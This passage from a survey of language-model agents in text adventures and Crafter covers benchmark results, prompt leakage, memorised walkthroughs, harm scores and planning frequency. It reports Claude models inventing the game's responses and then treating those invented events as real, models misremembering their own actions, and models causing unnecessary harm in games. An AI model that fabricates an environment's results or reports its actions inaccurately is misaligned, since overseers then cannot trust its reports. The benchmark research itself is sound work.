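| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jericho score | 10.0% | 16.2% |
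| Runs that completed the game | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Runs that gained points in the last 25 steps | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| New observations in the last quarter of a run | 37.9% | 52.8% |
| First-time commands that led to a new situation | 65.8% | 76.5% |
| Runs with a repeated cycle of actions | 52.4% | 51.2% |

The largest differences between models that think and those that don't appear late in a run, after most models have tried the obvious things. The models that think then find new places and situations more often, and their first attempts at a command are more likely to work. But they get into repetitive loops just as often as the others. Thinking seems to help them more with finding new things to do than with detecting that an old plan has failed.

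The comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking, because the two groups contain different models. The thinking group includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which probably play better for other reasons too. When the same model plays with and without thinking, the difference is much smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.5% on Jericho with up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of thinking per step and 13.0% without. o3 scored 14.2%, 15.7% and 16.1% at its three effort settings, from lowest to highest.

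### Models that write the game's side of the conversation

TALES sends each reply to the game word for word, so a model has to stop after a single command. Several Claude models released after Opus 4.6 often wrote a command, made up the game's response, and kept adding commands and responses, sometimes until they reached an invented ending. On later turns, they treated the invented events as real.

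Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of the 1,100 Claude Opus 4.8 replies they checked. On the same games and seeds, the model's average best score was 38.9% when it submitted commands through a tool and 5.3% when it typed them directly. Opus 4.8 scored only 17.3% over all of Jericho with the tool, so the runs in this check must have come mostly from easier games, and the size of the drop would probably be different on the full set.

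The tool is a function called submit_command. One extra sentence in the prompt asks the model to use it, and only the text in the function's command field goes to the game. To find out whether the tool gives a model an unfair advantage, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, which can play with or without the tool. It scored 16.2% on Jericho without the tool and 17.8% with it, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds.

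The researchers regard the tool as a standard interface rather than a repair. They did not want the harness to pick the first command out of a long reply, because that would add special help for particular models. The distinction is slight, since either solution would keep the invented text from reaching the game. The 5.3% and 38.9% figures describe the same model, and a reader who saw only the lower one would badly underestimate how well it can play. GPT-6 Astra also used the tool in its 500-step runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needed it and typed its commands directly.

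### Information that leaks into the prompt

Other harnesses often give a model information that a player would have to discover. Cui and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by having it play TextWorld's cooking games with the kinds of information that four other systems supply. Two of these systems, BALROG and Intelligent Go-Explore, were mentioned earlier. The other two are AgentBoard, a benchmark for language-model agents, and verl-agent, software for training them.

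| Information follows | Valid actions | Command patterns | Rules of the game | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALES | No | No | No | 18% |
| BALROG | No | Yes | Yes | 28% |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | No | Yes | Yes | 28% |
| AgentBoard | No | Yes | No | 32% |
| verl-agent | Yes | No | No | 39% |

Giving the model the list of valid actions more than doubled its score. Command patterns alone, which a player can also see by typing "help", nearly doubled it. Adding rules such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen" did not help further. Scores were slightly lower with more information, probably by chance or because of how the model used the prompt, since a correct rule is unlikely to make cooking harder.

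This test supports the general point that a few lines in a prompt can change a score as much as a better model would, but it did not include Jericho, so it does not show how many points the same help would add in *Zork I*. A list of valid actions might help more there because the parser is less predictable, or it might help less because a long game requires more than working commands.

The researchers then repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on the four synthetic collections in three conditions: with no extra information, with the contents of "help" in the prompt, and with valid actions in the prompt. They did three training runs of 150 rounds in each condition and tested the model on games it had not trained on. They left out Jericho because the model had little success even in ScienceWorld, which is easier.

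Lists of valid actions raised the success rate by as much as 60% in the simpler games. The gains were large in TextWorldExpress and ALFWorld, but TextWorld showed no similar gain, and performance in ScienceWorld fell. In both TextWorld and ScienceWorld, some valid actions make the task impossible to finish but look harmless in a list. ScienceWorld's lists also become very long, and training with them took about 54 hours, compared with 22 for the other two conditions.

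The help text was more dependable, improving results in every collection except TextWorldExpress, where "help" only repeats the task. Cui and colleagues conclude that training with valid actions can make a model rely on a list that it won't have elsewhere. The drop in ScienceWorld fits that conclusion, but the experiment used one small model. It also tested each version with the same help that version had during training, so it did not directly measure what happens when the list is removed.

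### Chatbots with and without a *Zork I* manual

*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested whether instructions help stronger models play *Zork I*. The study used versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, some with more than one thinking setting. A script passed text from a browser version of the game to the chatbot, then typed the chatbot's command into the game.

There were two prompts. The basic one told the chatbot that it was playing *Zork* and should answer only with commands. The advanced one, based on the game's original manual, listed useful commands, warned about the thief and the dark, explained that the player should put treasures in the trophy case, and gave the first two moves. Both prompts allowed the chatbot to reply "I give up". A run ended if the chatbot gave up, if the player died, or after 500 moves.

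No chatbot scored more than about 75 of the 350 points, and average scores were below 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and ChatGPT worst. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference. Only Claude ever gave up, while ChatGPT often continued for a long time without progress, returning several times to a mailbox it had already emptied.

With five runs per condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the manual. Gerrits acknowledges this. The number of runs is also unclear, since the paper lists six configurations and two prompts, which would make 60 runs, but reports 40. Still, a large effect like the one in TextWorld should have been noticeable. One likely reason for the difference is that the chatbots already knew most of what the manual contains. *Zork I* is famous and accepts ordinary English commands, while Qwen3-8B had no obvious way to know the exact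 phrasing that TextWorld wanted. The manual also does not solve the puzzles. (TextQuests, another benchmark built on Infocom's games, tests official hints that do.)

Gerrits's scores are lower than those in TALES, where Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 14.8% on *Zork I* in only 100 steps. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because Gerrits recorded the final score and stopped at the player's first death, whereas TALES records the highest score reached.

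Gerrits suggests that the chatbots' failures may reflect a basic difference from human understanding that larger models or more data would probably not remove. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved full scores on *Zork I* later that year, which counts against this view, although remembered solutions may have helped.

### Remembered walkthroughs

The strongest models start with a good deal of information about these games, as Astra's reference to the *Zork I* walkthrough shows. The output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, expressed concern about a grue before the word had appeared in the game's text. This is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the word from a joke or an encyclopedia rather than a solution to the game.

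A language model may remember a game's solution and still play badly. In Gerrits's study, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the maze in *Zork I* and wrote that the maze had a specific solution. Then it considered dropping objects to mark its path, as a player without the solution would. In one run, it dropped its lantern as a marker and later reached a dark area without a light. The chatbots' low scores therefore do not show that they had seen little or nothing of the walkthroughs in training, though Gerrits takes them as a sign of this.

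*FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of graphical adventure games separate from Jericho, reports a small test of what two models knew about specific situations in its games. GPT-4o's answers to 3 of 10 questions suggested that it had either seen the material before or made the answer up. In one case it knew what to do but failed to do it when it played. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of knowing the games, yet it played better.

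The thief and the unpredictable fights make *Zork I* difficult to complete from memory alone. Cui and colleagues report that earlier models would begin a remembered sequence and fall into loops after the first death or surprise, while Astra recovers and continues. They believe this ability to recover, more than better recall, separates Astra from earlier models.

The explanation is reasonable, but it rests mainly on reading transcripts, and the automatic counts support it only modestly. In its first 100 steps, Astra averaged 7.1 failures of rule learning and situated awareness per Jericho game, compared with 7.7 to 11.6 for the ten models at the top of the main ranking. A more direct test would put several models in the same bad situation and compare what they do next. TALES can replay a recorded run and give a model control at the last step, so this test would need little new software.

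Astra scored only 39.5% on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and 26.6% on *Trinity*, even though both are well-known Infocom games. It may remember only part of the solutions, or lose its place in them. It also earned full marks on many short amateur games, whose solutions are easier both to remember and to work out. The scores alone don't show whether Astra remembered those solutions or worked them out.

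To reduce the role of memorization, the researchers had Astra play *Break-In*, a less documented game that is not part of TALES, with the built-in hints turned off. A cockerel guards a chicken coop in the game. At step 177, Astra connected a red hat with the bird, reasoning that "a rooster has a red comb that stands out". It put the hat on at step 217, and at step 231 the cockerel inspected Astra's head and let it into the coop.

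This is a good example of solving a puzzle by analogy. Astra took 54 steps to get from the idea to its success, which suggests that it was not simply copying a list of commands. But this is one puzzle from one run, and even a less documented game may have a solution somewhere in the training data.

Testing a model on games written after its training would better show how much of its score comes from memory. If Astra did as well on new games as on Jericho games of similar length and difficulty, memory could explain little of its 66.9%, but if it did much worse, a large part of that score would be recall. The games would need to be matched carefully, because the new ones might be harder. Cui and colleagues suggest having one model write games and a person check them before another model plays them.

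Each new game would be useful only for a limited time, since published transcripts can end up in the training data of later models. TALES adds to this problem by releasing 47,022 logs of agents at play. Even for games with restrictive licenses, it publishes the list of commands, and some of those lists now lead to a perfect score.

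## Harmful actions and official hints in the Infocom games

The studies described so far judge an agent mainly by the points it earns. Infocom's games let the player steal, lie and kill, and sometimes award points for doing so. Two benchmarks built on 25 of these games count such actions separately from the score. Jiminy Cricket, from 2021, tested whether a trained agent could do less harm without making less progress in the game. TextQuests, from 2025, uses the same games to test language models, and also measures how much the games' official hint booklets help them.

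### Labeling the source code

For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had a group of students learn Infocom's programming language. The students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labeling every morally relevant event they found. The researchers then recompiled the games so that they print an identifier when a labeled event happens. Agents play the games through Jericho's interface, and the software picks out the identifiers and looks up the labels.

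A label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or someone else, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. The table gives some of the examples that guided the students.

| Degree | Harm to others | Harm to the player | Good done to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trespassing, lying, being rude | Minor discomfort, gambling | Feeding a piranha |
| 2 | Theft, injury, killing an animal | Concussion, risk of death | Helping a person altruistically |
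| 3 | Killing or torturing a person | Death | Saving a life |

In one scene, the player can help a victim, do nothing, steal from the victim or destroy evidence. The game gives no points for any of these choices, so an agent that learns only from points has no reason to prefer one to another. Under the labeling scheme, the theft is degree-2 harm to others, and a failed attempt to steal is degree 1.

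An action gets a harmful label if anything about it is bad, even if good reasons outweigh the harm, so killing someone in self-defense would still count. When two annotators independently labeled 42 scenes from three games, they agreed on the type of event every time and on its degree 95% of the time. This shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, though others might disagree with the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not represent absolute moral judgments and advise against using it in deployed systems.

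Under the labeling scheme, 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert-written walkthroughs were immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another scene gives no reward for helping an old man.

### An artificial conscience

Hendrycks and colleagues added what they called an artificial conscience to CALM, the agent that uses a small language model to propose commands and learns which of them earn points. The conscience is a second language model, RoBERTa, trained on short descriptions of everyday right and wrong. It turns each proposed command into a sentence, such as "I steal wallet.", and gives it an immorality score, f(a). The agent then adjusts its estimate of the command's value, Q(c, a), where c is the recent text of the game:

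- If f(a) is above 0.39, the new value is Q(c, a) − 10.
- Otherwise, the value stays the same.

CALM chooses commands at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each value. Suppose it has two options, "steal wallet" with a value of 5 and "help man" with a value of 3. Without the conscience, it steals the wallet 88% of the time. The conscience's penalty lowers the value of stealing to −5 and its probability to about 0.03%, which effectively bans the command.

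For each game, the researchers trained five separate agents, which started 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through an expert walkthrough. The later starting points let them test agents in scenes the agents would never have reached on their own. The harm score is the sum of the degrees of all harmful actions toward others in an episode, so one killing counts as much as three lies. Progress is the share of the remaining points the agent earned. An agent that started with 150 of 350 points and finished with 170 would have made 10% progress (20 of the remaining 200).

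| Player | Harm per episode | Remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| CALM with the true labels as its conscience | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced harm by 39% and barely affected points. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64% in one place, but its tables give 39%.

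The version with the true labels did much better, which suggests the main weakness was RoBERTa's judgment. On a hard set of moral questions, RoBERTa was right only 63.4% of the time. Its input was also just the command, without the surrounding scene, so "I take wallet." was the same input whether the wallet belonged to the player or to someone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward whenever it did something immoral. Even with the true labels, the harm score was 1.26, about ten times the score under the ban. An agent learns from a lower reward only after it has done the harm, while the conscience acts before the agent chooses.

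These agents are now mainly of historical interest, and their low scores limit what we can learn from the experiment. They earned less than 4% of the remaining points, so they rarely got far enough for a conflict between avoiding harm and winning to matter much. The expert walkthroughs suggest that some games do have this conflict. They average 34 points of harm in *Zork I* and none in *Deadline*, a detective story. In *Zork I*, the agent with the true labels earned 2.6% of the remaining points, compared with 5.3% for ordinary CALM.

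### TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests frozen language models on the same 25 games. On each turn, the model receives the full history of the game, including its own earlier reasoning, and replies with a brief explanation and one command. A run ends when the model finishes the game or after 500 steps, by which time the history can exceed 100,000 tokens.

Infocom sold many of its games with printed extras called "feelies", some of which contain information the player needs. Every model gets the text of these extras and plays each game twice, once without hints and once with the complete text of the game's InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklet.

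The harness also saves the game after every command, and the model can return to any earlier step by typing "restore" and the step's number. This option is available even in the TextQuests runs "without hints". It raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10 percentage points.

Phan and colleagues measure progress by checkpoints they marked in each game, such as solving an essential puzzle, instead of the games' own points, which often reward exploration rather than progress in the story. They record the largest share of checkpoints that a model completes at any time. The harm score is again the sum of the degrees of harm of the model's actions in a game. They average both measures over the 25 games.

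| Model | Progress, no hints | Harm, no hints | Progress, hints | Harm, hints | Games finished, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 70.0% | 21.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 19.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 30.4 | 61.4% | 31.4 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 60.4% | 17.2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 60.6% | 25.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 11.4 | 37.5% | 15.3 | 0 |
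| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 17.8 | 32.2% | 18.2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.4 | 7.7% | 7.0 | 0 |

None of the 22 models in the study finished a game without hints. The study tested the models of mid-2025, and newer ones would almost certainly do better. In TALES, Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in *Zork I* within 500 steps, with no hints and no way to restore the game.

### What the hints isolate

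Hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress and helped every other model at least a little. In Gerrits's study, the *Zork I* manual, which does not solve the puzzles, made no visible difference. These results suggest that the models knew how to play but lacked the solutions, though the comparison is loose because the studies used different models and rules.

These hint booklets are decades old and may have been in the models' training data. The large gain from including the booklet in the prompt suggests that the models could not recall the hints and use them during play on their own.

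If a model fails even with the full solution in front of it, the problem must be in carrying the solution out. The hint runs come close to testing this, but the booklets give a series of hints for each puzzle, from vague to explicit, rather than a walkthrough. The hints for the dam in *Zork I* reveal that the player can turn a bolt with a wrench, but must first activate the control panel using buttons in the Maintenance Room. The player still has to find the wrench, get to the dam and fit this task in among all the others. A model that fails at the dam may have misread the hints, missed the wrench or got lost.

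A shortage of steps explains little of the remaining gap, at least up to 800 steps. Phan and colleagues let five models continue to 800 steps with the hint booklet in the prompt. GPT-5 rose from 70.0% to 74.7%, and the other four gained between 1.4 and 3.2 points.

The runs with hints also show differences between models that score about the same without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini all made between 22% and 24% progress without hints. With hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60.6%, GPT-4.1 37.5% and Grok 3 mini 32.2%. All three had the same information, so they differed in how well they could find the relevant hint in a long document and act on it. Someone choosing a model to follow long instructions would learn more from the runs with hints than from those without.

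A stricter test of execution would put the complete walkthrough in the prompt. The model would then only have to copy commands, keep its place in the list and recover when a random event, such as a visit from the thief, disrupted the sequence. Comparing the three conditions would show how much of a model's difficulty comes from discovering solutions, from turning hints into a plan and from following a given plan.

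### Lost routes and false memories

Some of the clearest execution failures in TextQuests are unrelated to the booklets. In *Wishbringer*, the player climbs a cliff and must later reverse the directions to get back down. Most models struggled with this, although they had typed the directions themselves and the whole route was still in the prompt. *TextQuests* (2025), Hugging Face's summary of the study, reports that all the leading models also had difficulty in the maze in *Zork I*.

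Models also recalled their own actions incorrectly. In *Zork I*, they dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later recalled leaving it in the Studio. Sometimes a model recalled picking up an object that it had never taken. As the history grew, models became more likely to repeat earlier actions and less likely to make new plans.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this kind of failure "inventory amnesia" and describes a model that reports holding a matchbook it dropped hundreds of turns earlier. In Phan and colleagues' example, however, the model correctly reports dropping the matchbook but gives the wrong location. A harness that showed the player's inventory on every turn would correct the first error, but would not help a model that is looking for the matchbook in the wrong room.

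Phan and colleagues suggest that long histories cause these errors, which is plausible because the errors became more common as the history grew. But later parts of a game are also harder and contain more places and objects to track. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting a model twice from the same late position, once with the full history and once with a short, accurate summary.

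Models may also waste reasoning on easy moves. Models that wrote more text per step generally made more progress, but the benefit shrank beyond a certain amount. Many steps only involve walking between rooms, so an efficient agent would save its effort for the puzzles. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* goes further and says that agents spend the same computation on a trivial move as on a complex puzzle. Phan and colleagues' comparison of progress with text per step can't establish that, because two models with the same average could divide their effort very differently.

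### What the harm score says about a model's values

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the TextQuests harm score as one of six tests in an index of how risky leading models are. It describes the test as measuring how likely a model is to take "intentionally harmful actions". But the score adds up labeled events, including some that a player could cause by accident, such as frightening someone. It therefore doesn't measure probability or intent.

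The prompt also gives the models a reason to do harm, since it sets finishing the game as their goal and includes no instruction to avoid hurting anyone. A person who kills a troll in *Zork I* reveals very little about how they treat people, and the same is probably true of a language model that recognizes the game.

Some harm is necessary to win, and the expert walkthroughs give a rough idea of how much. They average 22.8 points of harm per game when followed from the beginning and 14.4 when followed from 40% of the way through, so the first 40% accounts for about 8 points. GPT-5 made 38% progress without hints and had a harm score of 17.2, roughly twice what a skilled player would need to get that far. With hints, it made 70% progress and scored 21.8, while the walkthroughs cause about 15 points of harm in their first 70%. These estimates assume that TextQuests counts the same kinds of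 harm as Jiminy Cricket and that checkpoints are spread evenly through the walkthroughs. If so, GPT-5's unnecessary harm stayed about the same or fell slightly when it had hints, even though its total harm rose.

A model can have a low harm score simply because it made little progress. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score without hints, 7.4, but it made only 4.8% progress. That is about 1.5 points of harm per percentage point of progress, compared with 0.5 for GPT-5.

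Being stuck can also raise a model's harm score. When Phan and colleagues extended Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs without hints from 500 to 800 steps, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, but its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Very little of the extra harm can have been necessary for that progress. The published results do not show which actions were responsible, but a few loops of repeated actions could account for much of the increase, which would be better evidence of poor planning than of cruelty. For example, if a game gave a degree-2 label to every failed attempt to kill a character, a model that tried 100 times in one game would add 200 points to its score there and 8 to its average over 25 games.

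Comparisons between models with similar progress are more informative. Grok 4 and o3 both made about 31% progress without hints, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. With hints, their progress was again similar, and their harm scores were 31.4 and 17.2. Because the gap appeared in both sets of runs, it probably reflects a real difference in how the two models play. That difference could be repetition, a greater willingness to try anything that might work, or indifference to harm, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

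Researchers could learn more by asking the model to finish the game without hurting anyone unnecessarily. They could then count the harmful actions that no checkpoint requires, treating repeated attempts as one. A model that still attacked harmless characters would be ignoring an explicit instruction, which is more relevant to how it might behave outside a game.

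## Language models that play Crafter themselves

A language model can play Crafter without being trained on the game if a harness describes the screen in words and carries out the action the model names. In 2023, GPT-4 used a harness that asked it nine questions before every action, and it unlocked about as many achievements per game as the best agent trained for a million steps. In 2024, GPT-4o unlocked about a third of the game's 22 achievements with a much simpler harness. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to improve small open models through planning and practice.

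### From picture to text

SmartPlay gives the model a short description of the screen at every step. Wu and colleagues print an example from a moment when the player has just moved west:

| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| Nearest object of each kind | Water (5 steps south-west), grass (1 step west), sand (4 steps south-west) |
| What the player is facing | Grass |
| Vital levels | Health, food, drink and energy, all 9 out of 9 |
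| Inventory | Nothing |

The description would list the nearest tree if one were in view, so there is none. To get wood, the model has to explore, with little to suggest which way to go. If a step means one move, the water could be in any of three cells. The model also can't tell whether the water is a pond or a large lake, but can still reach it by walking south-west and checking the new distance after each move.

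With text, the model doesn't have to interpret an image. The text also names the objects, which probably helps more. An agent that learns from pixels has to discover by trial and error that a certain green pattern yields wood, but a language model given the word "tree" can already predict that it yields wood.

The model still has to explore, plan and survive, and remembering places may be harder for it than for a person at the screen. SmartPlay's standard prompt covers only the last five steps, so it no longer includes a lake that the player passed twenty steps ago.

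### SPRING reads the paper

SPRING, the GPT-4 agent from 2023, gets its knowledge of the rules from the source text of Hafner's paper. Wu and colleagues had a language model turn the paper into notes in three stages:

1. It reads each paragraph and judges whether the paragraph would help a player or explains the rules. It discards the rest.
2. It answers four questions about each remaining paragraph, covering useful information, things to seek or avoid, the game's objectives and the available actions.
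3. It merges the answers and removes duplicates.

The notes then go into the prompt at every step of the game. Before each action, GPT-4 also answers nine questions:

1. Which objects are in view, and what does each provide and require?
2. What was the last action?
3. Does the player meet the requirements for using each object?
4. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
5. What are the three most important subtasks?
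6. What does the top subtask require, and what should the player do first?
7. What are the five best actions, and what does each require?
8. Does the player meet those requirements?
9. Which of the possible actions is best?

The questions form a directed acyclic graph, a set of one-way links with no loops. Each link shows that one answer depends on another. Question 8, for example, needs the list of actions from question 7. If C is the notes, dₜ the current description and q a question, the answer at step t is:

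answer(q) = model(C, dₜ₋₁, dₜ, answers to the questions that q depends on, q)

The harness searches the final answer for the name of one of the 17 actions. If it finds none, it carries out the interact action.

With GPT-4, SPRING had a Crafter score of 27.3 and a return of 12.3 over five trials. It ate a cow and drank water in every game. It made stone pickaxes and collected iron more than ten times as often as the trained agents, which rarely reached those achievements by chance.

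GPT-4 never placed a stone, even though this takes a single action once the player has one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Hafner's paper, which does not describe placing stones as useful. This explanation is doubtful, because the notes in SmartPlay, which come from SPRING, list "Place Stone" as an objective and suggest blocking arrows with stones. GPT-4 may have skipped it in favor of tasks that led to better tools.

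The paper was not written as a player's manual, and the notes have gaps and mistakes. They omit how much wood a table needs, so in SmartPlay GPT-4 regularly tried to build one with 1 wood, failed, and then succeeded with 2. They warn against spiders, which Crafter does not have. They also describe waking up as the way to start an episode, but it is an achievement the player earns by sleeping.

### What made SPRING work

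Wu and colleagues removed parts of SPRING to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Full SPRING | 12.3 |
| Notes without the rule that a wood pickaxe needs a table | 9.4 |
| Notes on the actions only | 8.2 |
| No notes | 0.5 |
| General instruction to think step by step, instead of the nine questions | 7.3 |
| All nine questions in one list, without the graph | 4.3 |
| Final question only | 2.4 |
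| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 3.3 |

The notes and the questions were both necessary. Without notes, GPT-4 did worse than an agent that picks actions at random, which has a return of 2.1. A random agent often falls asleep and wakes up by accident, and a model that has no reason to sleep would miss this easy achievement.

The graph helped by keeping each prompt short. When GPT-4 received all nine questions as a list, it might note early on that mining stone requires a pickaxe, then ignore this when choosing an action. Results from the step-by-step version also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.4 around an average of 7.3.

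When the researchers deleted the rule about needing a table, GPT-4 tried to make a pickaxe without a table and failed. It then tried to make a sword, and eventually worked out that it needed a table. A frozen model can therefore learn a rule during a game, but the delay lowered its return by about three points.

The poor result without notes fits Wu and colleagues' view that Crafter was new to GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, the month Hafner's paper appeared. But *Mars* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules. The two results are compatible because many of the rules resemble Minecraft's, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling a rule at the right moment in a game. The tests may also have used different versions of GPT-4.

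SPRING was expensive to run because it called GPT-4 nine times per step, at about 6 cents a call. A game took around 300 steps and at most 500, so the longest games could cost about $270.

### AgentKit adds memory and reflection

SPRING considers only the last two screens, so it can't follow a plan for long or keep a record of what it has learned. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentKit*, built an agent on a similar graph of questions and added several kinds of memory:

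- **Subgoals.** The model sets three subgoals at a time, each with a test for when it is complete. It keeps them until it judges that they need changing.
- **Reflection.** Before it reviews its subgoals, it summarizes the last 25 steps.
- **Skills.** It builds a library of named skills, and writes feedback on each one based on every earlier step in which it used that skill.
- **Knowledge base.** It lists facts that the notes leave out and tries to fill them in by watching what happens.

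The agent also gets a fuller description than SPRING's, listing the four cells around the player, the two nearest objects of each kind and the achievements still to unlock. The model can repeat an action several times without another round of questions, which cut the cost by about a third.

In one game, the agent reached a tree at step 6 and added the amount of wood needed for a table to its list of unknown facts. At step 8 it tried to build a table with 1 wood. The description showed no table, so the agent concluded that it had too little wood, collected more and built the table by step 11.

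AgentKit had a return of 12.8 over three games, about the same as SPRING's 12.3 given the variation between games. It cost about $138 per game, compared with an estimated $243 for SPRING. When Wu and colleagues ran SPRING with the cheaper GPT-4-turbo, its return fell to 7.1. This suggests that AgentKit's design made up for a weaker model, but the comparison is inexact because AgentKit used a mixture of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5.

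AgentKit scored 20.6 on Crafter, lower than SPRING's 27.3. Wu and colleagues say SPRING tended to unlock less important achievements at random, which raises its score because the scoring formula rewards variety. But part of the gap may come from the small number of games. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a diamond in any game. The diamond term in the formula, ln(1 + s), should then be ln(11) ≈ 2.40. In three games, however, the agent will usually find no diamond, and the term will be zero. The term averages only 0.98 over many three-game samples and 1.30 over many five-game samples. A score based on a few games therefore tends to be too low, and the fewer the games, the larger the error.

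SPRING and AgentKit are now mainly of historical interest. They show how much a harness could improve the performance of models from 2023 and early 2024, but stronger models may need less help.

### BALROG's simpler test

BALROG prompts the model for an action directly, without a graph of questions. The prompt lists the 22 achievements and the 17 actions, with a short note on what each action needs. For example, the note for making a wood pickaxe includes a nearby table and some wood, but not how much wood. Paglieri and colleagues use SmartPlay's style of description and run each model on ten maps.

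They test models in two modes. In the first, the model receives only text. In the second, it also receives an image of the current screen, while the history remains in text. The results, as average progress, are from 2024:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.7% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.2% | 33.5% |
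| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.7% | Not tested |

The top four text results are effectively tied, because the standard errors are between 1 and 3 points. GPT-4o's 33.1% is about 7 achievements per game, while SPRING's return implies 12 or 13. The older GPT-4 did much better with SPRING's notes and questions than GPT-4o did with BALROG's short prompt. The models in BALROG could collect wood, make simple tools and fight, but did not learn to build a shelter for the night.

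BALROG's overall average is a poor guide to a model's ability in Crafter. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21.0% over all the games but 30.2% in Crafter. One reason is that Google's software flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so the model scored zero in that game.

### What images add

Images did not reliably help the models. An image contains information that the text leaves out, such as the positions of other trees and the shape of a lake, which should help a model that can use it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better with images and GPT-4o did worse, but with ten games per model these changes could be due to chance. Llama 3.2 90B's drop from 31.7% to 14.5% is much too large to be due to chance.

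Paglieri and colleagues tested whether Crafter's flat, tiled pictures were too unfamiliar by redrawing the game in 3D with Minecraft's own models and textures, which are common on the web. Performance did not improve and was sometimes slightly worse, so an unfamiliar style of picture is unlikely to be the main problem. They suggest that the language models had learned to describe images rather than to act on them, and that Claude may have benefited from training on computer use.

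Both modes included the text, so this experiment doesn't show how well a model can play from the image alone. An image-only test would be closer to what Hafner's trained agents and human players faced.

### How often an agent should plan

Under ReAct, the model reasons before every action. *Learning When to Plan* tests whether this is too often. Llama 3.3 70B played Crafter through BALROG on 100 maps per condition. It wrote a plan every 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, depending on the condition, and in one condition it never planned. Between plans, it gave only an action, with its latest plan still in the prompt.

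| When the model plans | Share of the maximum reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.3% | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 37.9% | 11,511 |
| Every step | 34.9% | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps worked best. Planning at every step used more than three times as much text and scored barely higher than not planning at all. The 3-point gap between planning every four steps and planning at every step is less than one achievement per game, but it is probably not due to chance. If scores varied from game to game as much as Llama 3.1 70B's did in BALROG, the standard error with 100 maps would be about 0.85 points for each condition.

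The researchers explain the result by weighing what a new plan adds against what it costs. The benefit is the expected future reward under the new plan minus the expected future reward under the old one. The cost has three parts:

cost of planning = cost of the text + cost of the delay + cost of instability

They model instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. Perfect plans would cause no instability, however often the agent made them. Each new imperfect plan, though, may send the agent in a different direction. A player might walk ten steps toward some iron, decide to look for food instead, and then turn back for the iron, getting neither.

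The researchers use this formula to think about the problem and did not measure its terms in Crafter. Their evidence for instability comes from a second game, in which the agent must find its way through a network it can only partly see. Agents that planned at every step doubled back the most. Very long prompts may also have made it harder for the model to use the important information.

The best planning frequency depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, also did worse when it planned at every step, partly because it sometimes confused the markers for a plan with those it had learned to put around its own reasoning. Models asked to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan at every step or not at all.

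### Training a model to decide when to plan

The researchers therefore trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to choose when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by Llama 3.3 70B, in which the larger model planned at varying intervals. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Crafter. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the same actions with the plans removed.

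| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.4% | 21.0% |
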